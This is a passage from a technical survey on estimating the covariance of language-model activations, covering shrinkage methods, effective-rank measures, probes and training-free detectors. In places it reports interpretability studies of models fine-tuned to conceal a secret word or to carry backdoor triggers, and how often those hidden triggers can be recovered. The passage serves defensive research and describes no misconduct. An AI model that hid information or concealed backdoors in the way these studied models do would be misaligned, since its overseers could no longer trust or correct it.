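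The formula for n_eff needs the squared correlation along each direction, but these curves come from dot products, which average the correlation over all directions, weighted by variance. Squaring that average gives too small a value, which makes n_eff too large. For example, if half of the variance has a correlation of 0.8 and the other half has none, the average is 0.4, whose square is 0.16, but the average of the squares is 0.32. The curve also has a sampling error of about 1/√(rP) for P texts and participation ratio r, which is 0.01 for 500 texts and a ratio of 20.

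Subtracting each text's mean from its activations before computing S removes the part they share and leaves samples that are closer to independent. The resulting matrix describes only the variation within texts.

### Diagonal and ridge estimates

If more texts are not available, the researcher has to add an assumption about the true covariance. The simplest is that the coordinates do not vary together:

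D = diag(S₁₁, S₂₂, …, S_dd)

The diagonal estimate keeps each coordinate's variance and sets every covariance to zero. It requires estimating only d numbers, each with a relative error of about √(2/n), or 6% for 500 activations, and it has an inverse as long as every coordinate varies. It is wrong whenever coordinates are correlated. In the earlier example with rows (5, 2) and (2, 2), the variance is 6 along (2, 1) and 1 along (1, −2). A point one standard deviation from the mean in either direction has a squared Mahalanobis distance of 1, but the diagonal estimate gives 1.56 along (2, 1) and 0.44 along (1, −2). The result also depends on the choice of coordinates, so rotating the activations would change it.

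The ridge estimate adds a constant to every eigenvalue and leaves the eigenvectors alone:

S + λI

This makes sense if the empty directions really have a variance of about λ, which a researcher cannot check from the sample. In the pure-noise example with 500 activations, a new activation has a squared length of about 3,597 in the empty directions. With λ = 0.01, these directions add about 360,000 to its squared Mahalanobis distance, which should be about 4,096 in total. The 500 activations used to compute S have no component in these directions, so if a researcher set an alarm threshold from their distances, every new activation would exceed it.

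The constant has the units of a variance, so a value that suits one layer may be far too large or too small for another. Setting it to a fraction of the average variance, tr(S)/d, adjusts it to each layer's scale. The constant still matters most where the data give the least information. In *Compression Hacking*, Zang, Ning and colleagues (2025) add such a constant to the covariance of language models' hidden states, then sum the logarithms of the eigenvalues to measure how much a model compresses its representations. They found a few large eigenvalues and a long tail of tiny, nearly equal ones, which inflate the measure. With so many tiny eigenvalues, the added constant can determine the result.

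### Shrinkage

Shrinkage mixes S with a matrix that has the same variance in every direction:

(1 − α)S + αμI, where μ = tr(S)/d

Shrinkage replaces the sample covariance S with (1 − α)S + αμI, where μ is the average eigenvalue of S. This keeps the total variance the same and moves every eigenvalue towards the average. Up to an overall factor, it is a ridge estimate with λ = αμ/(1 − α). The method Olivier Ledoit and Michael Wolf published in 2004 is distinctive because it computes α from the data, by minimising the expected squared error of the whole matrix.

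The optimum takes two lines to derive. Let Σ be the true covariance, B the expected squared error of S (the sum over all entries), and A the squared difference between Σ and μI. Because S is right on average, the two errors do not interact, and the mixture's expected squared error is (1 − α)²B + α²A. This is smallest at

α = B / (A + B)

A and B must both be estimated from the sample. The scatter of the individual terms (xᵢ − m)(xᵢ − m)ᵀ around S gives an estimate of B, and the squared difference between S and μI gives an estimate of A + B. For Gaussian data, α is about (1 + r)/(1 + r + n(1 − r/d)), where r is the true participation ratio. For pure noise, r equals d, so α is 1 and the method correctly discards S and keeps only μI. With r = 50, n = 500 activations and d = 4,096 coordinates, α is about 0.09.

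*DEFTS* (2026), which classifies images from a handful of examples, derives the same kind of mixture from Bayesian statistics. It starts from a prior belief that the covariance is a multiple of the identity. If that belief counts as much as ν samples, α is ν/(n + ν). *DEFTS* also pools deviations from each class's own mean. Subtracting the means uses up one sample per class, so K classes with k examples each count as K(k − 1) samples. Likewise, a hundred prompts in two classes of 50 count as 98. With two examples per class, the covariance was so unstable that *DEFTS* also inflated the estimated variance by a constant factor.

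Ledoit and Wolf's formula needs the spread of the individual activations, which cannot be recovered from the running sums in the last section. For streaming data, *Mahalanobis PatchCore* (2026), a method for industrial anomaly detection, suggests the Rao-Blackwell version, which needs only the finished matrix and the sample size. Oracle Approximating Shrinkage (OAS) needs only the same two inputs, and both of these formulas assume Gaussian data. *Membership Inference Attacks on Sequence Models* (2025) describes OAS as particularly effective in its setting, where the samples are copies of a model and the coordinates are the losses on successive tokens.

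### When one direction dominates

Shrinkage works badly on the spectra that massive activations produce. Suppose 4,095 directions have variance 1 and one direction has 99.9% of the total, the share that Delisle and Tan found in the middle layers of Qwen-2.5-7B. The average variance μ is about 1,000, because the large direction is part of the trace. The participation ratio is about 1, so with 500 activations α is about 0.004. Even this small α adds αμ = 4 to every eigenvalue, although the true variance of the ordinary directions is 1. It also barely reduces the noise in their nonzero eigenvalues. Without the large direction, the same formula would set α to 1 and return the correct variance everywhere.

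The calculation above assumes Gaussian data, and massive activations are far from Gaussian. If 0.8% of the tokens produce the large variance, a sample of 500 contains only about four of them, so the estimate of that variance is very noisy. Ledoit and Wolf's α rises to about 0.2, and the amount it adds to every eigenvalue rises to about 200. The researcher should therefore drop the outliers or set their direction aside before shrinking what remains.

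Zang and colleagues propose Principal Component Smoothing, which replaces μ with the largest eigenvalue and sets the mixing weight to 0.9 by default. They prove that this is more stable than Ledoit-Wolf shrinkage when a few eigenvalues dominate the spectrum. But every eigenvalue of the result lies between 90% and 100% of the largest one, so the matrix is stable mainly because little of S is left in it. It therefore does not work as an estimate of the covariance, though it may be fine for their purpose, which is to compute a score for ranking models. The rank correlation between that score and measured ability rose from 0.445 to 0.965 across 18 models.

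Even without an extreme outlier, linear shrinkage may not suit every eigenvalue, because it adjusts them all along one straight line. Robinson and Latimer (2025), in *Spectrally Robust Covariance Shrinkage for Hotelling's T² in High Dimensions*, point out that it has at most two adjustable parameters and can perform poorly when the data contain many strongly correlated signals. Nonlinear shrinkage gives each eigenvalue its own correction. Their version raised the power of an anomaly test (the chance of catching a real anomaly) by up to 50% over leading alternatives at a false-alarm rate of one in 10,000. Their main results require more samples than coordinates, which means more than 4,096 independent activations for a 4,096-dimensional layer. The method also keeps the sample's eigenvectors, so it cannot correct a leading eigenvector that points in the wrong direction.

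### Keeping the leading directions

A researcher can also trust only the k largest eigenvalues and spread the remaining variance evenly:

Σ_k = Σᵢ≤k λᵢvᵢvᵢᵀ + σ²(I − Σᵢ≤k vᵢvᵢᵀ), where σ² = (tr(S) − Σᵢ≤k λᵢ)/(d − k)

Here λᵢ and vᵢ are the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of S. Leaving out the σ² term makes the matrix singular again. This estimate fits activations that consist of a few strong directions plus noise of equal variance in every direction. It fits badly when the eigenvalues decline gradually, because no value of k separates signal from noise. It also averages away real differences among the remaining directions. The leading eigenvalues keep their upward bias, as with the eigenvalue of 10 that was estimated as 19.

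*Rewriting or Reweighting?* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) combines the two ideas by reducing the activations to a few coordinates and then shrinking the small covariance matrix with α fixed at 0.1. The sample only has to be large enough to estimate the small matrix, but the method discards any variance outside the chosen coordinates.

### A comparison on harmful prompts

Mohammad and Bayazıt (2026), in *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics*, tested several of these estimates side by side in HERALD, a detector of harmful prompts. At each layer of a frozen model, they recorded the last-token activation for harmful and safe prompts and computed the direction

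S_W⁻¹(m_harm − m_safe)

where the m's are the two class means and S_W is the covariance within the classes. The inverse reduces the weight of directions in which prompts of the same class already differ a lot. A small classifier then judges a new prompt by how its activations line up with these directions from layer to layer. The scores below are F1, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 100. The first row uses the difference of the means and no covariance.

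| Inverse | Llama-8B | Mistral-7B | OLMo2-7B | 100 training samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.8 | 85.5 | 88.5 | – |
| Unregularised | 61.3 | 59.8 | 63.7 | 52.1 |
| Diagonal | 85.2 | 84.9 | 88.2 | 78.3 |
| Ridge, λ = 0.01 | 86.0 | 85.9 | 89.0 | 81.7 |
| Ledoit-Wolf | 86.3 | 86.3 | 89.3 | 79.6 |

The unregularised inverse was about 25 points worse than ignoring the covariance, and the best regularised one was only 0.5 to 0.8 points better. Mohammad and Bayazıt attribute the failure to raw covariances that cannot be inverted. That is certainly the case with 100 samples, but it is less obvious for the other columns, since the full training set has more than 10,000 samples. Directions with almost no variance, made worse by rounding errors, may be the cause there.

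Ledoit-Wolf led ridge by 0.3 to 0.4 points on the full data, less than the 0.5 that Mohammad and Bayazıt count as significant. With 100 samples, ridge won by 2.1 points, although they credit Ledoit-Wolf with an advantage there in their text and caption. One possible reason for ridge's lead is that Ledoit and Wolf's α minimises the error of the matrix, which comes mostly from the large eigenvalues. The detector uses the inverse, which depends most on the small ones, so the α that is best for the matrix may not be best for the detector.

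### Checking an estimate

Wang and colleagues checked their sample size by repeating the calculation on five different sets of ten million tokens, using the attention output of a middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B. They measured effective rank as exp(−Σ p_k log p_k), where p_k is the k-th singular value divided by the sum of all singular values. The effective rank averaged 2,523.2 over the five runs, with a standard deviation of 0.4. Each singular value's standard deviation was at most 0.49% of its mean.

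For independent Gaussian samples, that last figure would be 1/√(2n), or about 0.02%. The worst singular value therefore varied as much as if the ten million tokens were about 21,000 independent ones. This estimate is rough and pessimistic because it takes the worst of thousands of values from only five runs, but correlation between tokens would also lower the effective number of independent tokens.

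The same paper also lists an effective rank of 2,506 for the attention output of the same layer. The gap of 17 is about forty standard deviations, too large to be sampling noise, so it presumably comes from some difference in the setup. At ten million tokens, such differences matter more than the sample size.

Repeating the calculation cannot reveal a bias that all the runs share. For example, five samples of 500 activations would each give an effective rank below 500, and these estimates might agree closely even if the true effective rank were higher.

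Few researchers can do five runs of that size, but anyone can split one sample in half. The split should be by text, not by token, because neighbouring tokens in different halves would make the halves agree too well. Prompts from the same template should also stay in the same half. Since the batch update can merge partial results, the researcher only has to keep two sets of running sums, one for each half, which give matrices S_A and S_B.

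If the halves are the same size, the ratio ‖S_A − S_B‖ / ‖S_A + S_B‖ estimates the relative error of the combined matrix, where ‖·‖ is the Frobenius norm. The errors in the two halves are independent, so the difference between the errors is typically as large as their sum.

The leading directions need a separate comparison. *Rewriting or Reweighting?* compares two sets of k directions, the columns of U_A and U_B, by their overlap, ‖U_AᵀU_B‖²/k. The overlap is 1 if the two sets span the same space and about k/d if they are unrelated, which is 0.002 for ten directions out of 4,096. Measuring overlap is safer than matching eigenvectors one by one, because eigenvectors with similar eigenvalues can swap places or mix between halves. If the study uses a single direction, the cosine between the two halves' estimates is enough. Mohammad and Bayazıt found that their harm directions had cosines above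 0.97 between random splits of the data, at every layer.

The researcher should also check the eigenvalues of one half against the other half's data by computing vᵢᵀS_Bvᵢ, the variance of the second half along each eigenvector vᵢ of S_A. In the pure-noise example with 500 activations per half, the leading eigenvalue of S_A is 14.9, but the variance of the second half along the same direction is about 1. Replacing each eigenvalue with this held-out variance is a simple form of nonlinear shrinkage that works even with fewer activations than coordinates.

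Finally, the researcher should recompute each number the study reports, such as an effective rank or a detection score, from a quarter, a half and all of the texts. Two halves of the sample can both give a participation ratio of 96 when the true value is 160, but the ratio will still rise as the sample grows.

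## Why the model is not trained first

Researchers use the phrase "without training" for three claims. The weakest is that the weights of the studied model stay fixed. A stronger one adds that the researcher trains no readout, which is a second model that turns activations into a label or a description. The strongest is that the researcher fits nothing to labelled examples. A covariance matrix computed from general text, at a layer chosen in advance, satisfies all three. Many methods that their developers call "training-free" still use labels.

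### Where labels get in

In *Training-Free Policy Violation Detection via Activation-Space Whitening in LLMs*, Rachmil, Shapira and colleagues (2025) use no gradient descent, but they choose their detector's layer and alarm threshold with a small labelled set. Kwon and colleagues also train no readout. They take the cosine between a prompt's activation and a mean activation, then report the layer where it correlates best with the behaviour they want to predict. *Prototype Fusion* (2026), a detector of unusual images, averages activations within each class and so needs class labels.

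*ReMaD* (2026) comes closer to using no labels. It drops the low-variance directions of a covariance matrix before inverting it, and sets the cut-off from the shape of the spectrum. It keeps 99% of the variance if the spectrum has a thin tail and 95% if the tail is thick. This needs no validation set, although someone still had to choose the two percentages. When the method classifies inputs, it needs a mean for each class.

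Using labels to choose a layer fits only one number, but it can inflate a result. Suppose none of a model's 32 layers is related to a behaviour, and a researcher computes one rank correlation per layer over 30 prompts. Each correlation would have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of about 0.19. If the layers were independent, the highest correlation would average about 0.38. Neighbouring layers are similar, so the actual average would be lower. The layers Kwon and colleagues chose had correlations between 0.77 and 0.92, which selection alone is unlikely to produce.

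### Fine-tuning changes the activations

The method keeps the model's weights fixed mainly because fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller dataset, changes the activations that the covariance is supposed to describe.

Training changes a weight matrix more in some directions than in others. In gradient descent, each example contributes a term gzᵀ to the update, where z is the layer's input and g is the gradient at its output. The total change Δ is a sum of such terms. For a linear layer and full-batch gradient descent, Hameed and colleagues show that ΔᵀΔ is so close in shape to the second-moment matrix of the inputs that either can be used in place of the other. Since ‖Δv‖² = vᵀΔᵀΔv, Δ acts most strongly on directions v in which the inputs are already large.

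In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) studied how 33 models fine-tuned on narrow material, such as false facts about baking or risky financial advice, behaved on unrelated text. They ran each model and its original on 10,000 ordinary texts and averaged the difference between the two models' middle-layer activations at each of the first five tokens. They interpreted these averages by converting them into likely words and by adding them to the model's activations while it wrote. An AI agent given these results and allowed five questions to the models identified the broad training objective in 91% of cases, compared with 39% for an agent allowed 50 questions but not given the results.

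They measured a shift in the mean. If the shift at a position is the same for every text, it leaves the centred covariance there unchanged, so someone comparing only centred covariances could miss it entirely. Pooling positions would bring part of the shift into the covariance, because it differs between positions.

Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, measured how far fine-tuning moves activations relative to their usual spread. Their models had learned to hide a secret word. They scaled all activations to the same length, took the squared distance between the fine-tuned and original activations for the same token, and divided it by the original model's variance across neutral prompts. The table gives the median over 20 secret words:

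| Model | Neutral prompts | Prompts about the secret word |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.09 | 0.30 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.10 | 0.26 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.10 | 0.52 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.18 | 0.72 |

The shift's effect on the covariance depends on how much the shift varies between prompts. If the shift had mean zero and varied independently of the original activation, its full size would add to the total variance, so a value of 0.72 would raise the total variance by 72%. In all four models, the secret word was easiest to recover from tokens before the user's message. The activations at these tokens are the same for every prompt, so the covariance at any one of these positions is zero in both models.

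Heavier training changes the spectrum. In *LLM Pretraining Shapes a Generalizable Manifold* (2026), fine-tuning a language model on time series cut the effective rank of its activations on text from about 165 to 25 and worsened its predictions of text. But *Astra* (2026) reports that effective rank rose after two kinds of low-rank fine-tuning, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. The direction of the change depends on the training, so a researcher can't infer the original model's spectrum from the fine-tuned model's.

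The training objective also matters. In *Rewriting or Reweighting?*, Wang and colleagues tracked the low-dimensional spaces of activations associated with repetition and with sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Supervised fine-tuning moved these spaces substantially, while training on rewards mostly left them in place and changed how the model used them. A classifier trained on labels picked the coordinates for these spaces, so the result may not hold for a layer's full covariance.

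Some fine-tuning changes the activations much less. Minder and colleagues found little or no readable trace of ordinary chat training. They also found that adding one unrelated text for every ten narrow ones greatly weakened the traces of narrow training. A frozen chat model has already been fine-tuned by its developer, so freezing it only ensures that the matrix describes the model the researcher set out to study.

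### Readouts that learn the answer

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a label from activations. With 4,096 coordinates, a linear probe can fit any labels, even random ones, to almost any 4,097 activations, so high accuracy on its training data doesn't show that the activations encode the label. Accuracy on new data can also mislead, because the probe may have learned something that only correlates with the label, such as which word the activation comes from.

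The usual check is a control task, which Barez and colleagues credit to Hewitt and Liang (2019). In the version for words, the researcher gives each word a random label, trains an identical probe on those labels, and subtracts its accuracy from the original probe's to get the original probe's *selectivity*. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) reports negative selectivity for two properties of grammar, the distance between linked words and a word's depth in the sentence structure, meaning that probes predicted the random labels more accurately than the real ones.

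*Learning to Read Out* (2026) reports a more extreme case. A probe on an untrained Pythia-6.9B had an accuracy of 0.928 at identifying which of two people named in a sentence receives something. The random weights evidently passed on enough information about the words for the probe itself to do the task.

Readouts that are themselves language models have knowledge of their own. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested them on six kinds of factual question, such as which currency a country uses. A readout trained to answer questions about Llama 3.1 8B's activations was right 64% of the time, and the ordinary model, given the text and no activations, did equally well. For Ministral 8B, the readout scored 61% and the ordinary model 68%. A method that avoids training by inserting activations into an untrained copy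 of the model did worse, scoring 38% for Llama and 27% for Ministral.

Controls can also support a probe's result. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether copying a hidden state from a model's written reasoning would help it answer directly. It trained control probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position in the reasoning. All 50 real probes beat their controls, by an average AUROC margin of 0.28 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B. AUROC is the chance that a probe ranks a random positive case above a random negative one.

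Estimating the covariance matrix uses no labels, so the estimate cannot fit them. A researcher can still fit labels by using them to interpret the matrix, for example by searching 4,096 eigenvectors for the one that best separates harmful from harmless prompts. Avoiding training also does not show that the model uses what the researcher found. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) raises this point about probes, and it applies equally to eigenvectors.

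### Labels, cost and repeatability

Labels are scarce in many settings, and Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2026), in *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning*, tested how much detectors of unusual text lose without them. They averaged each text's activations over its tokens and computed one mean and one covariance from ordinary texts. The score for a new text was its squared Mahalanobis distance. Their alternative, ReSCOPED, trains a small network of about 8 million parameters on the same activations. One benchmark, CLINC150, tests whether a detector can spot requests that a digital assistant does not cover, and the other, SST, whether it can tell film reviews from other text. The scores are AUROC:

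| Model and detector | CLINC150 | SST |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, covariance | 0.791 | 0.965 |
| BERT, ReSCOPED | 0.815 | 0.802 |
| BERT, best fine-tuned | 0.821 | 0.981 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, covariance | 0.856 | 0.939 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, ReSCOPED | 0.856 | 0.764 |
| Qwen3-4B, covariance | 0.903 | 0.951 |
| Qwen3-4B, ReSCOPED | 0.900 | 0.949 |

Fine-tuning BERT, an older and weaker model, added 0.03 and 0.016 over the covariance. The covariance on the frozen Qwen3-4B did better than the fine-tuned BERT on CLINC150 and worse on SST, though the two differ in model as well as method. On Qwen3, the small trained network never clearly beat the covariance, and on SST it caught up only with the 4B model. Calling either detector "label-free" is slightly generous, since someone had to know that the reference texts were ordinary.

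Saving computation is a good reason to avoid training a large model first, but a weak reason to avoid training a small one. Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, trained a network of 3.3 billion parameters on one billion activations with 2,048 coordinates each. By their formula, this takes 6 × 3.3 billion × 1 billion, or about 2 × 10¹⁹ operations, and it took 5.6 days on one GPU. Summing the outer products for a covariance of the same activations takes 2 × 2,048² × 1 billion, or about 8 × 10¹⁵ operations, which is over 2,000 times fewer. (Both methods also require running the language model on a billion tokens.) Liu and Han note that training Gemma Scope's sparse autoencoders took more than a fifth of the computation used to train GPT-3. But ReSCOPED trains in two minutes, and a linear probe also takes little computation.

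A covariance is also easy to reproduce, because the same activations always give the same matrix, up to rounding. A trained model depends on its random starting point and on when training stops. Blasi Núñez and colleagues averaged their results over two training runs and seven secret words, and recovering one more word in one run raised their average by about seven points. A covariance still depends on the prompts, token positions and treatment of outliers, so two research groups can use the same formula and still get numbers that aren't comparable.

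### What trained models add

The case for training is that a covariance leaves out most of the structure in the activations. It describes only how pairs of coordinates vary together, and its eigenvectors give at most d perpendicular directions. Researchers who train sparse autoencoders expect a layer to represent many more concepts than that, with only a few active at any token. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) writes such an autoencoder as

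f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc), x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

where x is the activation, x̂ is its reconstruction, σ is a nonlinear function, and f has many more entries than x. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises using many entries of f at once. Each column of W_dec is then a candidate for a single concept, and the columns need not be perpendicular.

Luo and colleagues wanted to avoid assuming that concepts are directions at all. Theirs is a diffusion model, a network that learns to remove noise from data and can therefore generate new samples. They compared its activations with real ones by the Fréchet distance,

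‖m₁ − m₂‖² + tr(S₁ + S₂ − 2(S₁S₂)^½)

where the m's are the two means and the S's the two covariances. For a Llama model with one billion parameters, generated activations were at a distance of 0.53 from real ones, and a sparse autoencoder's reconstructions were at 1.99. Two sets of real activations differed by 0.22 because of sampling error. But this distance depends only on means and covariances. Random draws from a Gaussian with the measured mean and covariance would score about 0.22 too, so the result doesn't show that the diffusion model learned anything a covariance lacks.

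Their other tests are better evidence. For each of 113 yes-or-no concepts, they found the single unit that best predicted it and measured its AUROC on new examples:

| Source of the unit | Llama 1B | Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| Coordinate of the layer's output | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| MLP neuron | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| Diffusion model | 0.84 | 0.87 |

The diffusion model's units performed best on both models, and sparse autoencoders did no better than the raw coordinates. The units were learned without labels, but labels were used to choose among them.

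They also mixed real Llama 8B activations half and half with noise, restored them with the diffusion model, and put the results back into the language model. The language model's prediction loss rose by 0.05, compared with 0.20 for a sparse autoencoder's reconstructions. The mean and covariance of the activations can also be used to restore them. For Gaussian data with unit-variance noise, the best estimate along an eigenvector with variance λ is the mean plus 2λ/(λ+1) times the noisy value's deviation from its own mean. The comparison doesn't include this baseline, so it is unclear how much of the improvement requires a trained model.

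Other trained models describe directions in words. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one language model to describe an activation and another to rebuild the activation from the description. Training used the rebuilt activation in place of labels. Blasi Núñez and colleagues gave such a model the difference between fine-tuned and original activations, and its descriptions often contained the secret word. Further training on such differences raised the share of descriptions containing secret words not used in training from 9% to 36% for Qwen2.5-7B, but only from 6% to 10% for Gemma-3-12B.

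However, Minder and colleagues' untrained method scored highest in a direct comparison on three models fine-tuned to give harmful advice. An AI agent used each method's output to work out what the fine-tuning had done, and a grader scored the answer from 1 to 5. The untrained method averaged 3.55, compared with 3.18 for a model trained to answer questions about activations and 2.67 for the natural language autoencoder. An agent that could only question the models scored 1.80.

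In *Towards Interpreting Any Residual Stream Direction by Scaling Activation Inversion*, De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write text that produces a given direction. Anyone can check the text by running the original model on it. On new activations, the best of 64 attempts had a cosine of 0.87 with the target, after subtracting the mean activation from both. The best match in ten million tokens of existing text had a cosine of 0.60. The method worked less well for narrow content. When the direction came from a backdoor, 69% of the texts named the trigger if it was a topic, but none did if it was a three-digit code.

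A covariance gives directions but not their meanings, so its eigenvectors would be natural inputs for this model. De Schamphelaere and colleagues tested it on activations, autoencoder features, steering vectors and directions from fine-tuned weights, but not on eigenvectors.

### Training as a later test

Fine-tuning can still be useful after the covariance has been measured, to test whether a statistic computed on the frozen model predicts how training will go. *Understanding and Guiding Layer Placement in Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) found that the GPT-2 layers with small activations and a low effective rank were the hard ones to optimise. However, *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* (2026) found that the effective rank of the unembedding matrix, which is a property of the weights, did not reliably predict how well OLMo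 models learned Python code.

A successful prediction doesn't show that the statistic identified a cause. A stronger test is to train only the components the statistic selected and compare the result with training a random set, as work on synergy between attention heads does with reinforcement learning. The random set should have activations of similar size, because gradient updates are largest along directions in which the inputs are large. High-variance components may therefore respond more to training even if they have no special role in the behaviour.

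Minder and colleagues tested the cause without further training. For each fine-tuned model, they computed the average difference between its activations and the original model's. They then replaced the part of every activation along that direction with the original model's value. The loss on the fine-tuning data rose in all three models, so the shift was helping them fit that data. On ordinary text, the loss fell for Qwen and Llama. It rose slightly for Gemma, but replacing the part along unrelated directions had a similar effect.

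## What one layer's spectrum shows

Researchers usually summarize a layer's spectrum by its effective rank. Several different formulas are called effective rank, and their values for the same layer can differ by a factor of twenty.

### Several numbers called effective rank

Suppose a centred activation matrix, with one row per token, has singular values 3 and 1. The eigenvalues of its covariance matrix are proportional to the squares, 9 and 1. One version of effective rank divides each singular value by their sum, which gives shares p of 0.75 and 0.25, and computes exp(−Σ p log p), the exponential of the entropy. The result is 1.75. The same formula applied to the eigenvalues, with shares of 0.9 and 0.1, gives 1.38. The participation ratio is 10²/(81 + 1) = 1.22. The table adds three more measures, and a layer with 1,000 directions in which the i-th eigenvalue is 1/i:

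| Measure | Singular values 3 and 1 | 1,000 eigenvalues, 1/i |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the singular values | 1.75 | 787 |
| Entropy of the eigenvalues | 1.38 | 180 |
| Participation ratio | 1.22 | 34 |
| Stable rank (total variance / largest eigenvalue) | 1.11 | 7.5 |
| Directions holding 90% of the variance | 1 | 473 |
| Directions holding 90% of the sum of singular values | 2 | 815 |

Researchers could therefore correctly report that this layer uses 79% or 3% of its dimensions, depending on the measure. A hundred directions account for 69% of its variance.

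The first four measures always come in this order, because each gives less weight to small eigenvalues than the one above it. *Layer by Layer* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2025) contains a theorem that puts the first below the second. Its proof assumes that the singular values and the eigenvalues both add up to 1. Because the eigenvalues are the squares of the singular values, this is possible only when a single value is nonzero.

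Papers rarely give these measures separate names. Wang and colleagues use the singular values and Eliasof uses the eigenvalues, but both cite Roy and Vetterli (2007). The formula in that paper works for any matrix, so the result depends on whether it is applied to the activations or to their covariance. *Differential Functionalism* (2026) calls the participation ratio "effective rank". *Compressible Softmax-Attended Language under Incompressible Attention* (Lee, 2026) counts the directions needed to reach 90% of the variance, and *ReasonCACHE* (Gupta, Isola and colleagues, 2026) counts those needed to reach 90% of the sum of singular values. *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models* (2025) uses the first formula in the table but computes it for each batch and averages the results, so a batch of 2,000 tokens can never give a value above 2,000.

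Measures of effective dimension also disagree widely in real models. *A Single-Layer Model Can Do Language Modeling* (2026) measured a small language model whose state has 2,496 numbers. The stable rank was 40 and the participation ratio was 398, while capturing 90% of the variance took 1,131 directions.

Outliers also affect the measures differently. Suppose one direction has 96.6% of the variance, the share that massive activations gave the leading direction in the middle layers of Llama-3.1-8B, and the other 4,095 directions share the rest equally. The participation ratio is 1.07, but the entropy of the singular values gives an effective rank of about 2,830. As *Representations Have Trajectories* (2026) explains, one dominant direction has little effect on the entropy version as long as a spread-out tail remains. A high entropy-based effective rank is therefore not evidence that a sample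 is free of outliers.

### Attention outputs use fewer directions

Wang and colleagues compared the spectra of the attention block's output (after the output projection), the MLP's output and the residual stream after the whole layer. Their main models were GPT-2, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B. At each site they collected ten million activations, dropped any whose length was more than five standard deviations from the average length, subtracted the mean, and computed the entropy of the singular values.

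The effective rank of the attention output was about 60% of the dimension, compared with about 90% for the other two sites. In Llama-3.1-8B, the attention output had an effective rank of 2,351 out of 4,096 in layer 7, 2,506 in layer 15 and 2,654 in layer 23. The residual stream's effective rank stayed between 3,611 and 3,664.

The full spectra of layer 15 are consistent with this. In the attention output, 74.7% of the singular values were larger than 1% of the maximum, and in the MLP output and the residual stream, all were. These spectra also suggest that the length filter worked in Llama, since a direction with 96.6% of the variance would reduce the typical singular value to about 0.3% of the maximum.

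A direction with little variance could still matter to the model, so Wang and colleagues tested this too. They kept only the n leading directions of the activations at one site, ran the rest of the model, and computed

(L_zero − L_n) / (L_zero − L_original)

where L is the prediction loss and L_zero is the loss when the whole activation is set to zero. To recover 99% of the loss, the attention output needed 39.1% of its dimensions (about 1,600), the MLP output 95.3% and the residual stream 96.9%. The three percentages have different baselines. Setting the residual stream to zero wipes out everything the model has computed so far, while setting one attention block's output to zero removes a single contribution. The last 1% is therefore a larger absolute loss for the stream, which makes its test the more lenient one, and the stream still needed far more directions.

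### The role of the output projection

Let z be the 4,096 numbers that the heads of one Llama-3.1-8B layer produce for a token before the projection, and W the projection matrix. The block's output is Wz, and its variance along a direction e of length 1 is

‖v‖² × (variance of z along v), where v = Wᵀe

The output can have little variance in a direction because the heads vary little along v or because the projection makes v short. For example, if the heads have a variance of 4 along v and ‖v‖² is 0.01, the output's variance in that direction is 4 × 0.01 = 0.04.

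Wang and colleagues computed both factors for every principal direction of the output. The output's variance followed that of the heads in the leading directions, but the steep fall at the end of the spectrum came mainly from the projection. They suggest that the heads overlap. Each of the 32 heads can write to 128 directions, so the block can fill all 4,096 only if no two heads share a direction.

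Each head may also use fewer than its 128 directions. A head's output is an average of its value vectors, and Gupta and colleagues found that in most heads of a pretrained model, these vectors used less than half of the available dimensions.

### The same layer on other prompts

The figures of 60% and 90% are not constants of the transformer. The table gives the effective ranks that Wang and colleagues list in an appendix for the middle layers of several models, with the percentage of the dimension in brackets:

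| Model and text | Attention output | MLP output | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, mixed text | 515 (67%) | 703 (92%) | 656 (85%) |
| Pythia-160M, mixed text | 434 (57%) | 594 (77%) | 662 (86%) |
| Pythia-2.8B, mixed text | 1,670 (65%) | 2,252 (88%) | 2,327 (91%) |
| Qwen3-4B, mixed text | 1,122 (44%) | 1,485 (58%) | 990 (39%) |
| Qwen3-8B, code | 2,410 (59%) | 3,495 (85%) | 2,000 (49%) |
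| Qwen3-8B, Chinese | 2,356 (58%) | 3,558 (87%) | 3,140 (77%) |

In Qwen3-8B, the residual stream's effective rank was 2,000 on code and 3,140 on Chinese text, 57% higher with the same weights, layer and formula. The effective ranks of the attention and MLP outputs differed by only about 2% between the two. For the attention output, such a small difference makes sense if the fixed projection determines the end of the spectrum. On code, the residual stream had a lower effective rank than the attention output, the reverse of the usual order. The same reversal occurred in Qwen3-4B on mixed text.

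Code may vary less than Chinese prose, or outliers may be the cause. Newlines, which are common in code, sometimes trigger massive activations. A cutoff at five standard deviations removes a group of equally long outliers only if they make up less than one token in 26, because a larger group raises the standard deviation too much. Any remaining outliers would lower the effective rank of the stream, where they persist through the middle layers. They would not lower the effective rank of the middle blocks' outputs, because those blocks add little to them. A median-based filter, like the one Delisle and Tan used, would distinguish between the two explanations.

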